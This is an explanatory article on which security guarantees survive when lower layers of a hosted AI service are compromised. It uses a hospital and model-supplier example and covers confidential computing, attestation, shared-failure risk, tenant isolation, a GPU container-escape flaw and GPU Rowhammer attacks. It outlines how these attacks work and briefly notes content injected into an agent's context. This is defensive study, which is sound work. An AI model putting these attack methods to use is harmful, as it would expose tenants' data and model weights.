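# Trust boundaries in layered AI systems: what still holds when a lower layer is compromised

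## What a trust boundary is, and the layers of an AI system

A trust boundary is a line in a computing system across which one party or component must not rely on another without a check. For example, there is one between two customers who rent space on the same server. An AI service has many trust boundaries because it runs on a stack of layers, usually owned by different companies: chips, system software, data, a trained model, the software that directs the work, and the records meant to show that everything is in order. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it to run correctly. When an attacker takes over a lower layer, some promises about the service fail immediately and others still hold, depending largely on the service's design.

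People who work on AI security rank this problem high. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than twenty industry leaders, officials and specialists to rank the areas where progress matters most. A national deterrence strategy came first and better information sharing second. The next two were engineering areas: permissions for AI agents, and confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect code and data in use. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for firms that would profit from these recommendations, though the ranking came from the people they consulted.

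### Assets, principals and threat models

An invented deployment illustrates the terms. A supplier has trained a model that answers doctors' questions from patients' records, and keeps the model secret because a competitor with a copy would get the product for free. A hospital sends in the records. The service runs at two sites on a cloud provider's GPU servers (GPUs are the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI), so neither the supplier nor the hospital owns the computers.

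*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines an asset as anything of value to a person or organisation, tangible or not. The hospital's main asset is the records, and the supplier's is the model weights. Weights are the numbers, often billions, that training produces and that determine how the model answers.

A principal is a source of requests. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) count people, machines, roles, groups and even encryption keys as principals. They also allow compound principals, such as a program running on a particular machine on behalf of a particular user. These are the useful ones for an AI service, where a request to the records database comes from the model-serving program, running on a rented server on behalf of a doctor. There may be good reason to trust the doctor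 but none to trust the server.

A threat model sets out who might attack, what they can already reach and what the defender wants to protect. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI systems built from several models and tools, sort attackers by access:

- Remote software access: the attacker can only send requests to the service.
- Privileged software access: the attacker controls the operating system or the firmware, as a dishonest cloud administrator would.
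- Digital hardware access: the attacker can read hardware metrics such as performance counters, typically by renting space on the same machine.
- Physical hardware access: the attacker can open the machine and copy its memory.

The hospital and the supplier need different threat models for the same service, so a design can satisfy one completely and fail the other. The hospital wants to protect its records and the supplier wants to protect its weights. Both want to keep these from the cloud provider and the other tenants, and each also wants to keep its own from the other.

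### Boundaries, assurances and the trusted computing base

The phrase "trust boundary" confuses even some engineers. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* reports that some learners got stuck on the word "trust", so the new edition of a standard textbook on threat modelling drops the word. The post also says that people use "boundary" to mean a place in the design, the policy that should apply there, and the technical system that enforces the policy, all at once. Disputes about whether a boundary exists are often about the enforcing system.

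A designer may draw a trust boundary around a container even if the vendor doesn't promise to defend it against hostile neighbours. A container packages a program with its files and shares the host's kernel (the core of the operating system) with other containers. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software, with its own operating system, and a hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical machine and keeps them apart. Tufts University's notes on drawing data-flow diagrams list both virtual machines and containers among the places where the level of trust changes. In its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, Microsoft promises to defend the separation between virtual machines, but says that ordinary Windows Server containers are not meant for tenants who may be hostile to each other.

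Microsoft's list comes close to defining a boundary as whatever the company has committed to fixing. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* objects to this and proposes instead that a company commit to every boundary it defines and publicly abandon any that prove indefensible. The objection seems fair as a point about how the word is used, but a published commitment is still useful evidence for someone choosing a platform, and the lack of one is a warning.

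An assurance is a specific promise about the system, such as "the host operator cannot read the model weights". (NIST calls the promise a "claim" and uses "assurance" to mean the grounds for confidence in it.) A promise such as "the service is secure" is too vague to be useful here, because nobody can say which component would have to fail to make it false.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must behave correctly for a given assurance to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* describes it as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. Lampson and colleagues stress that a good design keeps the TCB small and separates it from a much larger mass of software that can misbehave without affecting security.

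A machine therefore has a separate TCB for each promise made about it. If the supplier promises that a file has not changed since the supplier approved it, and the hospital checks this on its own computer, the cloud's disks and network are outside the TCB. For a promise that patient records stay secret while the model reads them, the TCB on an ordinary server includes the processor, the firmware, the hypervisor, the operating system and the staff who administer them. Microsoft counts administrators as part of the TCB for Windows because they can switch off its protections.

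### The layers

Banerjee and colleagues divide an AI system into application, software and hardware layers. A finer division helps here because data, models and agents go wrong in different ways.

| Layer | What it contains | In the hospital's service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware and firmware | Processors, memory and network cards, with the small built-in programs (firmware) that start and control them | The rented GPU servers |
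| Host software | The host operating system, device drivers and the hypervisor | The cloud provider's software, which also runs other customers' work |
| Data | Training data, reference documents and users' requests | Patient records and doctors' questions |
| Model | The weights, with the code that loads and runs them | The supplier's secret model |
| Orchestration | Schedulers, which decide what runs on which machine, and agents, programs in which a model chooses actions and calls other software | A scheduler that picks a site, and an agent that looks up records |
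| Compliance evidence | Logs, configuration records, test reports and certificates | The file that the hospital shows its regulator |

The layers are ordered roughly by dependence. Data and model sit side by side more than one above the other. Orchestration depends on the hosts it runs on, but a scheduler can also command those hosts to start a program or send a file. Compliance evidence comes last because it depends on all the other layers. For example, software on a host writes the log, so whoever controls the host may be able to change it.

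### Why compromise travels upward, and sometimes down

A program cannot reliably check the machine that executes it. Suppose the model-serving program checks whether anyone has altered the operating system underneath. It has to read the system files through the kernel, and a corrupted kernel can return clean copies. Computing a hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if the files change, does not solve the problem, because the suspect kernel still supplies the bytes and the suspect machine still performs the calculation and reports the result.

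Lampson and colleagues conclude that a machine that verifies a program before loading it does not need to keep the proof for outsiders, because anyone who relies on the machine to run the program already relies on it to identify that program correctly. NIST's guide makes the same asymmetry a design principle, under which a kernel must protect itself from applications but applications do not need to protect themselves from the kernel. The guide calls this a simplifying assumption and warns that it leaves the dependent parts exposed if the lower part is less trustworthy than the designer assumed.

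Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that the problem extends to the compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into something a machine can run. He first changed a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program for the Unix operating system, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he added another, which recognised the compiler's own source and put both changes back in. After compiling and installing this version, he could delete both changes from the source, and each new compiler built from the clean source using it would still contain them.

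Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level scrutiny protects against untrusted code, and that such flaws are harder to detect at lower levels. This applies to checks that depend on the corrupted tool, but it does not rule out a successful check made with different tools on a different machine.

A compromise can spread downward only if a lower layer accepts something from above and acts on it. Some model file formats, for example, can carry program code as well as numbers. If the host opens such a file carelessly, the code runs with the privileges of the program that opened it, and a file from the model layer has taken over part of the host. myctrl.tools' *SA-8(10) Hierarchical Trust* reproduces the general rule from NIST's catalogue of security controls, which says that dependencies should form an order without circles and that a trustworthy low component that depends on a less trustworthy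 higher one becomes only as trustworthy as the higher one.

Starting a computer poses the same danger. In the system that Lampson and colleagues built, each machine proves its identity with a private key in permanent memory. The start-up code then gives an operating system control of the whole machine. If that operating system can read the key, a bad one can impersonate any other that the machine loads, so compromising it compromises the machine. Their remedy is hardware that makes the key readable at reset and then hides it until the next reset. For machines that cannot defend themselves against a running program, they propose loading only programs whose hashes have been approved. That would stop a swapped model file, but not an approved file that was harmful from the start.

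A single compromise can also spread down through the layers and back up. Banerjee and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a malicious request to a model triggers a bug in a software library. The bug causes repeated access to certain rows of memory, and the resulting electrical disturbance changes model weights stored in neighbouring rows. The model then gives wrong answers.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

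"Compromised" is too coarse a term, because a failure in a lower layer may break one security guarantee and leave the others intact. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can read something. Integrity means that nobody can alter it without authority. Availability, in NIST's definition, means that an authorised party can access and use it on demand.

Suppose the hospital stores an encrypted backup of its records on the cloud provider's disks, keeps the key itself, and includes a built-in check against alteration. If the provider turns hostile, it can delete the backup and so destroy availability, but it can't read the records or change them without the hospital noticing. A neighbouring cloud customer who infers a patient's diagnosis from the timing of computations breaks confidentiality without altering anything.

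Security priorities depend on the asset. Banerjee and colleagues write in their survey that model weights need confidentiality because they are valuable and integrity because tampering produces wrong answers. For the database from which a model fetches recent knowledge, they emphasise integrity and availability, since a model cut off from it may answer from stale information.

Availability is usually the hardest of the three to defend from a higher layer. Whoever controls the power switch can turn the machine off, whatever the software does. Lampson and colleagues leave availability out of their access-control model and accept its loss in exchange for safety. When an untrusted component breaks, the system may wrongly refuse access, but it won't wrongly grant it. They call this "fail-secure". In a hospital, refusing access can do harm, so the rule needs more thought there than for a file server.

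### How an assurance outlives the layer beneath it

An assurance can survive the compromise of a lower layer in three ways: cryptography that someone checks outside that layer, hardware that shuts the layer out, or a second barrier that doesn't depend on it.

The standard cryptographic tool is the digital signature, a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. Lampson and colleagues note that a reader can fetch a signed message from an untrusted place and still be confident who signed it, so neither the storage nor the network belongs to the TCB. The signature has to be verified on a host that isn't compromised, because a compromised host can report success for any file. A valid signature also doesn't prove that a file is current, since last year's flawed model still has one, so Lampson and colleagues'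 system puts time limits on its signed certificates.

Encryption protects secrecy in the same way, as long as the compromised layer cannot get the key. But an ordinary model cannot work on encrypted records, so a normal server has to decrypt them first, which puts its operating system and hypervisor back in the TCB.

Hardware can keep them out. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a protected area of memory and decrypts the contents only to compute on them. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* says this preserves the confidentiality of data and the integrity of data and code even when the operating system is compromised, but makes no claim about availability. The hospital must also trust the processor and its maker instead of the host's software, and obtain attestation, which is signed evidence of what the machine is running, before it sends any records.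 Such protection only ever keeps out particular layers. Windows, for example, has a protected area that Microsoft promises to defend against code outside it, but a privileged component called the Secure Kernel can always read what is inside.

A second barrier can still protect the records after the first one fails. Suppose an attacker controls the host and has read the records. A firewall that permits traffic only to the hospital, and that has separate hardware and administrators, can still make it much harder to send the records elsewhere. The guarantee that the records stay on site may still hold, even though the guarantee that the host cannot read them has failed. NIST's guide calls for a mix of technical, operational and organisational barriers, with no reliance on any single one. Lampson and colleagues apply the idea to withdrawing a stolen key. A highly secure source and a highly available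 source must both confirm that a key is valid, so an attacker who captures the available source can at worst delay the withdrawal.

Independence is the condition designers most easily miss. Two barriers that rely on the same kernel both fail if the kernel is compromised. For example, Microsoft's Shielded Virtual Machines are meant to help protect a customer's secrets from a malicious host administrator. But this protection depends on the administrator being unable to compromise the kernel, and Microsoft doesn't commit to defending the boundary between the two. By default, it therefore doesn't promise security updates for ways to bypass Shielded Virtual Machines either.

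## Mapping which assurances depend on which layers

A diagram of a service usually shows its barriers but not the kernel, account or key that two of them share. To find shared dependencies, the designer has to write down what each assurance needs. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the assets and every party that can touch them.
2. Write each assurance as a sentence that a test could prove false.
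3. For each assurance, list everything that must behave correctly for it to hold. This is its TCB.
4. Take the listed components one at a time, assume that an attacker controls the component completely, and mark which assurances fail.

### The parties in the hospital example

A simpler arrangement would need a much shorter list. The chip maker NVIDIA compares three ways to deliver a model. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and sells access, the weights stay secret but the records go to the supplier. If the hospital downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, and runs it on its own machines, the records stay at the hospital. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes such a service, which runs offline on a host that blocks outgoing traffic by default and is available to more than 10,000 workers.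 This is probably the better choice for a hospital that can manage with an open model. The third way, confidential computing, is for cases where the supplier wants to keep its weights secret and the hospital wants to keep its records secret.

The hospital needs the supplier's secret model, so it takes the third option. The supplier encrypts the weights and packs the code that runs them into a guest image, the file from which a virtual machine starts. The cloud provider launches this image as a confidential VM, a whole virtual machine that runs under confidential computing. The processor signs a measurement (a hash) of what it loaded. A key broker, the service that holds the key to the weights, releases the key only if this measurement matches the reference value it expects. The hospital's own application checks the same evidence separately before it sends any records. It sends them over an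 encrypted connection that ends inside the confidential VM.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the responsibilities for such a deployment among seven parties.

| NVIDIA's party | In the hospital example | Others rely on it for | It must not get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | The supplier | Defining the approved workload and protecting the model | The hospital's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
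| Enterprise data owner | The hospital | Deciding which data may enter and what the service may keep | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
| Platform operator | The cloud provider | Availability and correct launching of machines | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Confidential-computing software provider | The vendor of the start-up and attestation software | Correct implementation, verifiable measurements and patches | Model keys, unless it runs the key service |
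| Application developer | The hospital's IT department | Authorisation and logging under the hospital's policy | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
| Key-release authority | An independent company that runs the key broker | Enforcing the release policy and auditing it | Administration of hosts or virtual machines, by default |
| End user | A doctor | Sending authorised requests | Model internals or administrative control |

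The table has no row for the company that makes the processor, although everyone in it depends on that company. Banerjee and colleagues count the hardware manufacturer as a party because it controls the design and the supply chain. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), customers cannot avoid this dependence, because the processor's lowest-level code is closed and nobody outside can rebuild it. The paper adds that the code is identical for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot vary it to target one victim. This gives some protection against a dishonest operator, but it also means a flaw in the code affects every customer at once.

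NVIDIA also lists what the design does not protect against:

- a malicious guest image from the model provider
- vulnerable code inside the confidential VM
- an application that logs sensitive requests
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels, which leak information through timing and similar effects
- physical attack
- denial of service by the operator.

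In the edition for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, NVIDIA also relies on the platform operator for "logs that exclude sensitive payloads". The secrecy of a hospital's records therefore still depends partly on the operator.

### Boundaries and adversaries

The parties are also potential attackers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of language models sold as services and defines five trust boundaries and six classes of adversary who cross them.

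- Between the client and the interface: a query-only user sends requests and may try to extract the model or its training data. A customisation user uploads training examples that weaken the model's safeguards.
- Between tenants: a side-channel observer infers other customers' requests from timing on shared machines. The same class includes someone who watches the encrypted traffic on the network.
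- Inside the context, the text that the model reads for one request: a content injector plants instructions in a document or web page. The developer's instructions, the user's question and outside documents all reach the model as one sequence of text, so current models have no point at which to enforce this boundary.
- Between the customer and the provider: the provider, or a reseller in between, can read data, substitute a cheaper model or overstate usage.
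- Along the supply chain: an attacker controls training data, model files or software libraries before they reach the provider.

Zhou and colleagues' "provider" owns or licenses the model and also operates the service. In the hospital example, the supplier and the cloud provider split that role, so the one boundary between customer and provider becomes three: hospital and supplier, hospital and cloud provider, and supplier and cloud provider. A design that covers only the boundary between the hospital and "the vendor" will miss the one between the supplier and the cloud provider.

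A protection tested at one boundary may fail when combined with other components. Zhou and colleagues describe a model protected by confidential computing whose serving software saves time by reusing stored work between customers. One customer might still infer another's requests from the delays. None of the 120 studies tested whether the protection survives this or any other combination of mechanisms at different layers.

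Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, goes further and claims that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, attestation can confirm that the approved agent is running, but it can't reveal that a referral letter contains instructions that mislead the agent. Many real attacks leave traces in more than one layer, so the claim describes the worst case. It is still the right assumption for filling in a matrix, because a defender cannot count on an attack leaving those traces.

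### Protections that need the provider's help

Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues evaluated, 20 are meant to protect against a dishonest or curious provider. Ten of those use cryptography or hardware: eight protocols that compute answers without exposing the input, GPUs with confidential computing, and a system that produces a mathematical proof that the model ran correctly. A customer such as the hospital cannot adopt any of these ten without the provider's cooperation.

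A customer can deploy six of the other ten on its own, but these six are much weaker. Five of them alter or hold back sensitive parts of a request. The hospital could remove patients' names this way, but it would still have to send the symptoms that the model needs. The sixth is a statistical test that compares a service's answers with answers from a reference copy of the weights. The hospital has no copy of a secret model, so it could only check whether the service's behaviour had changed over time.

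These counts describe one sample of papers, and deployability was among the points the two people classifying the papers agreed on least. But the result for cryptography and hardware hardly depends on their judgement, because all of those mechanisms require the provider's servers to run something.

The hospital therefore has to secure the provider's cooperation before signing, especially since none of the standards Zhou and colleagues compared requires providers to let customers verify which model answered. Some providers now offer such cooperation. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere has added confidential computing to a service that runs models for a single customer. Cohere also plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data.

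### From an assurance to a list of components

A testable assurance specifies who must be unable to do what to which asset. For example, to test "Nobody outside the supplier can read the model weights", a tester takes full control of the host and tries to copy the weights from memory.

For the weights, the list of things that must behave has at least five entries:

- The processor, including its firmware and the secret keys behind its attestation.
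- The GPU. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that protected GPUs typically rely on a confidential VM on the main processor and don't establish trust by themselves. Both therefore go on the list.
- The guest image, which handles the decrypted weights, and the tools that built it.
- The key broker, with everyone who can change its rules.
- The supplier's own storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out that the weights normally exist unencrypted there before anyone deploys them, and that a badly protected backup defeats everything downstream.

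With confidential computing, the supplier doesn't have to trust the cloud provider's operating system, hypervisor, disks or network.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate systemic risks from introduced risks. Systemic risks come with the components a service buys, such as a flaw in the processor's memory isolation. Introduced risks come from the builders' own design and settings, such as a key policy that too many people can edit. A careful review can remove introduced risks, but the hospital can do little about systemic ones except install patches quickly and limit how many assurances depend on one product.

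### How the risks combine

The percentages here are illustrative, because nobody has good figures for most of these events. Suppose each of the five components has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. The chance that all five stay sound is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so the assurance has about a 4.9% chance of failing. Each component the designer removes from the list lowers that chance by about one percentage point. The independence assumption matters little here, because the chance of failure can't exceed 5% however the components are connected, and it falls if they tend to fail together.

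For barriers that back each other up, the assumption matters a great deal. Suppose records can leave the site only if an attacker defeats both the confidential VM and a firewall, and each has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Now add a 1% chance of an event that defeats both at once, such as the theft of an administrator's account that can approve guest images and also change the firewall's rules. The total becomes

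0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 1.25%,

which is five times as high.

Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari (2026), in *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution*, derive this formula for systems that combine two methods of agreeing on an encryption key. It also applies to a hospital, because it requires only two barriers and a shared cause of failure. If *a* is the chance that the existing barrier fails independently and *c* is the chance of the shared cause, a second barrier cuts the risk by a factor of at most 1 + *a*/*c*. When *a* is 5% and *c* is 1%, the limit is six, and the actual reduction is from 5.95% to 1.25%, a factor of a little under five. Once the shared cause is as likely as the barrier's independent failure, a second barrier can at best halve the risk.

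It also follows that the hospital would do better to spend money on the shared cause than on the barriers. Improving both barriers fivefold, from 5% to 1% each, lowers the total only from 1.25% to about 1.01%, while halving the shared cause alone lowers it to about 0.75%. In the systems that Alotaibi and colleagues study, the components that expose both keys at once are a shared signing key, a shared host and a shared operator. An AI service can easily have all three.

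The formula treats attackers like random faults, but an attacker studies the service and picks the easiest way in. Estimates of physical accidents go wrong too. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, recounts the 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in which helium escaped into the tunnel much faster than the maximum credible rate in an earlier analysis. Such calculations are better for comparing two designs than for predicting how often either will fail.

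### Hidden dependencies and shared administrators

Shared causes are easy to miss because the diagram often omits them. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for running AI across many organisations' computers, warns that a model hosted locally may still need a foreign login service, a remote control system or a third party that holds its keys. It recommends listing login providers, signing keys, administrative access and backup locations, and recording whether the system can work offline. For the hospital, a second site gives little protection against an outage if doctors at both sites log in through the same service.

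The checks themselves can share a weakness. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that if both sites use AMD processors, the attestation from each leads back to the same AMD root key. The paper also describes how researchers extracted the secret behind the signing keys of one processor generation, which was enough to forge attestation on affected chips. Buying the second site's processors from another vendor removes that dependency but may leave one in the verifier, the software that checks the evidence. *TrustMee* (2026) notes that in verifiers which support several kinds of processor, a flaw in the code for one kind can compromise the checks for all. It proposes isolating the code for each kind, but the isolated pieces still run on the same underlying software, so a smaller common dependency remains.

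Another common mistake is to draw a boundary and then give one administrator control of both sides. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that anyone who can edit the key service's policy can in effect decrypt the weights, by adding a rule that grants themselves access. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* does not specify whether the key broker runs inside the same server cluster as the model or outside it. If it runs inside, the cloud administrators who must not see the weights may also administer the service that guards the key. Comparing the account names on each side catches this overlap more reliably than comparing job titles.

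In NVIDIA's model, the supplier both writes the guest image and defines which measurements count as approved. Attestation then proves to the hospital only that the machine is running what the supplier intended, so it doesn't protect the records if the supplier designed the image to copy them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that if any one party controls the build, the assurance fails for the others. They recommend opening the source code to audit and using a reproducible build, which always turns the same source into an identical file, so that the hospital or an auditor it trusts can build the image and compare it with the supplier's. NVIDIA thinks the parties can often agree without unrestricted review of each other's code, but accepts that high-stakes deployments may need it, especially where the code handles customers' data. The hospital's deployment seems clearly to be one of these,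 because it handles patient records.

### The matrix

The matrix below assumes that the hospital has reviewed and rebuilt the guest image, keeps its own reference values and checks attestation itself. The hospital's application runs on the hospital's own servers, where it looks up records and writes the log. The key that protects the backup stays on a separate hospital computer. "Guest image" in the matrix means an image with a harmful function that the review missed, so it still passes every check.

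| Assurance | Cloud provider's host software | Processor or its attestation keys | Key broker | Guest image | Hospital's application | One doctor's account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody outside the supplier can read the weights | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Nobody outside the hospital can read a record while the model works on it | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails for records that the doctor may open |
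| Every answer comes from the model version that the hospital approved | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Nobody can alter the stored backup without the hospital noticing | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Every lookup of a record leaves an entry in the hospital's log | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| A doctor gets an answer within thirty seconds | Fails | Fails | Fails when a machine next starts | Fails | Fails | Holds if the service limits requests |

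Each "Holds" is a prediction that a drill can test by deliberately compromising the component. In the host software column, "Holds" doesn't cover side channels or physical attacks, which are on NVIDIA's list of exclusions. On servers without confidential computing, the first three entries in that column would read "Fails".

The key broker's column depends on whether the hospital checks each machine itself. A compromised broker can release the weights to anyone, but the records stay safe because the hospital does its own checks. If it relied on the broker's checks instead, a compromised broker could approve a false machine, and both the secrecy of the records and the assurance of the model's identity would fail. A few days' engineering at the hospital might therefore change the cells for those two assurances.

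Some of the surviving assurances protect less than they seem to. If an attacker controls the hospital's application, the backup is still tamper-evident, but the attacker can enter false records before the application backs them up. If a thief uses a doctor's account, the log still records the activity, but under the doctor's name.

The processor's column is the hardest to improve. Using a different vendor's processors at the second site improves availability but weakens secrecy. If each vendor's product has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is only 0.01%. But the supplier's weights are at both sites, and a thief needs to break only one vendor's product to steal them, so the risk to secrecy rises from 1% to about 2%.

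## Isolating tenants on shared servers and GPUs

Cloud providers keep prices down by running several customers, called tenants, on the same server. A tenant that breaks out of its isolation and takes control of the host gains the powers of a dishonest cloud provider, so the host software column of the hospital's matrix also applies to other tenants on its server.

### Five ways to separate tenants

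Containers add the least overhead but provide the weakest isolation. A flaw in their shared kernel, or in the privileged software that sets them up, can give one tenant control of the whole machine.

A sandboxed kernel, such as Google's gVisor, adds a layer of protection between a container and the host's kernel. gVisor runs a second, smaller kernel as an ordinary program for each container. This kernel handles most of the container's requests itself and passes only a limited set to the host's kernel. An attacker then usually needs two flaws, one in the sandbox and one in the part of the host that the sandbox can still reach. Giving the container access to a GPU weakens this protection, because the sandbox has to forward the container's commands to the GPU driver in the host's kernel.

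A small virtual machine gives each tenant its own complete kernel. Kata Containers starts containers inside such machines, which have only the few virtual devices they need. The provider can assign a whole GPU to a virtual machine, and the GPU's driver then runs inside that virtual machine. The IOMMU, which limits the parts of the server's memory a device can access, prevents the GPU from accessing memory that belongs to the host or other tenants.

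Tenants can also share one GPU by taking turns on it, with everybody's data staying in its memory. Partitioning the GPU in hardware is safer. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides some data-centre GPUs into as many as seven parts, each with its own cores and memory. MIG doesn't separate anything on the host, so two containers with separate GPU partitions still depend on one kernel. Each tenant therefore also needs a virtual machine, and even then tenants are less isolated than if each had a whole GPU.

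A dedicated server has one tenant at a time, and that tenant also pays for the idle hours. If the hospital keeps its server busy 30% of the time, it pays for about 3.3 server hours per hour of work. A provider that put three such tenants on one machine could charge each about a third as much.

| Option | What tenants share | What an escape reaches | Cost in speed and utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
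| Container | Host kernel, GPU driver and often the GPU | The host and every tenant on it | Almost none, and idle capacity is easy to lend |
| Container with a sandboxed kernel | GPU driver and a smaller part of the host kernel | The same, but usually after two flaws | Slower for work with many file or network operations, little change for arithmetic |
| Small virtual machine | Hypervisor, processor and memory chips | The host, if the hypervisor has a flaw | Extra memory for each tenant, slower starts, and usually a whole GPU each |
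| Partitioned GPU with a virtual machine for each tenant | The same, plus the GPU's chip and firmware | Other partitions of the GPU, or the host through the hypervisor | Fixed slices, so one tenant's spare capacity cannot help another |
| Dedicated server | Network, storage and the provider's management system | The provider's other systems, only over the network | Full speed, but the tenant pays for idle time |

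### How one GPU component undid container isolation

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets a container use an NVIDIA GPU by connecting it to the driver as the container starts. To do this, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full administrator (root) privileges. In 2025 the security company Wiz found a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in how the helper accepted settings from the container's image, a file that the tenant supplies. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a tenant could use such a setting to make the helper load the tenant's own code, which then ran as root on the host.

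Here, a trusted program outside the container acted on untrusted input, and the barrier around the container didn't fail. This is how a compromise spreads downward through the layers. A designer who relies on containers therefore has to check which privileged programs run when a container starts and what they accept from its image.

MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation on 18 July 2025. That was only three days after NVIDIA published its security bulletin, so the record is weak evidence about later attacks. The flaw affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8. Wiz advises operators to start by patching hosts that run images from outside. It doesn't matter whether a host is reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives in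 the image.

Wiz had reported a similar escape in the same toolkit a year earlier, and had used comparable flaws to reach customers' data at the AI services Replicate and DigitalOcean. It concludes that tenants need at least one strong barrier between them, such as virtualisation, and that containers alone are never enough. Wiz sells cloud security software, but this advice doesn't depend on its products. If each tenant had a virtual machine with its own copy of the toolkit, the same flaw would have given the attacker root only inside their own virtual machine.

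### Rowhammer on GPUs

Virtual machines keep tenants apart by controlling which memory addresses each can use, but physically neighbouring cells in a memory chip can still disturb each other. The chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, and the bits are arranged in rows. Opening one row repeatedly makes charge leak from the rows beside it until a bit there flips. This attack, called Rowhammer, requires no permission to read or write the row that changes. Modern chips detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh their neighbours, but they can track only a limited number of rows at once.

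Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete NVIDIA GPU, a workstation card called the RTX A6000. They found only eight bits that they could flip in the four banks (sections of memory) that they tested. One was enough to ruin a model, because of how computers store weights. A typical 16-bit weight has the value

±2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024),

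where *e* is a whole number from 1 to 30 and *m* one from 0 to 1023. For a weight smaller than 1, the highest bit of *e* is 0. Flipping it to 1 adds 16 to *e* and so multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps everything that the model adds to it.

The team tried this on five image-recognition models. The most accurate fell from 80% accuracy to less than 0.1%, and on average eight attempts at placing the flip were enough to destroy over 99% of a model's accuracy. Two of the four flips they tried hardly changed accuracy because they landed in *m*, where they could change a weight by at most about 6%. The attack also required that attacker and victim take turns on one GPU, that the victim's software reuse freed memory immediately, and that error correction be off. Lin and colleagues argue that either MIG or giving each tenant a whole GPU would block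 the attack, since two tenants' data would then never share a memory bank.

### From a flipped bit to the host

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need the victim's data. It flips bits in the attacker's own page table, which lists the physical memory a program may use. With a corrupted table, an ordinary program could read and write all of the GPU's memory. On an A6000 without error correction, the researchers stole cryptographic keys from another program and copied the weights of a language model. They also changed a single instruction in a shared NVIDIA code library, which cut the accuracy of five image models to about 0.1% without touching their weights, so a hash of the weight file would not have revealed the change.

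The attack then moved from the GPU to the host. The IOMMU confined the GPU to the buffers it uses to exchange messages with its driver, as it should. But the researchers found dozens of places where the driver, which runs in the host's kernel, used values from the GPU without checking them. In one of these, a false message length made the driver write past the end of its own storage, and the researchers used this to gain root access on the host.

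The IOMMU enforced the boundary between the GPU and the driver, but nothing checked the data that was allowed to cross it. The researchers recommend that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted. Two other Rowhammer attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, did need the IOMMU to be off, but Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that off is the default in BIOS settings, which control how a computer starts.

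*GPUBreach* targets GPUs attached directly to the host. If a virtual machine has the GPU to itself, the attack corrupts a driver inside the attacker's own virtual machine, so it should give root access only there. Even if MIG keeps tenants' data in separate banks, the attack might still work, because the attacker starts by corrupting its own page table. Lin and colleagues list the effect on both MIG and confidential computing as unknown.

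### Defeating error correction

NVIDIA mainly advised countering these attacks by switching on error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores check bits beside the data. These workstation cards probably store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a different single-bit error, which the hardware then corrects wrongly without reporting an error. In the *GPUHammer* tests, ECC slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and took about 6.5% of the memory, which is why some cloud providers leave it off.

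In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced far more flips by hammering the important rows harder. With ECC off, they got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four cards, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. At that density, some flips fall within the same 16 bytes. In four banks on each card, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips.

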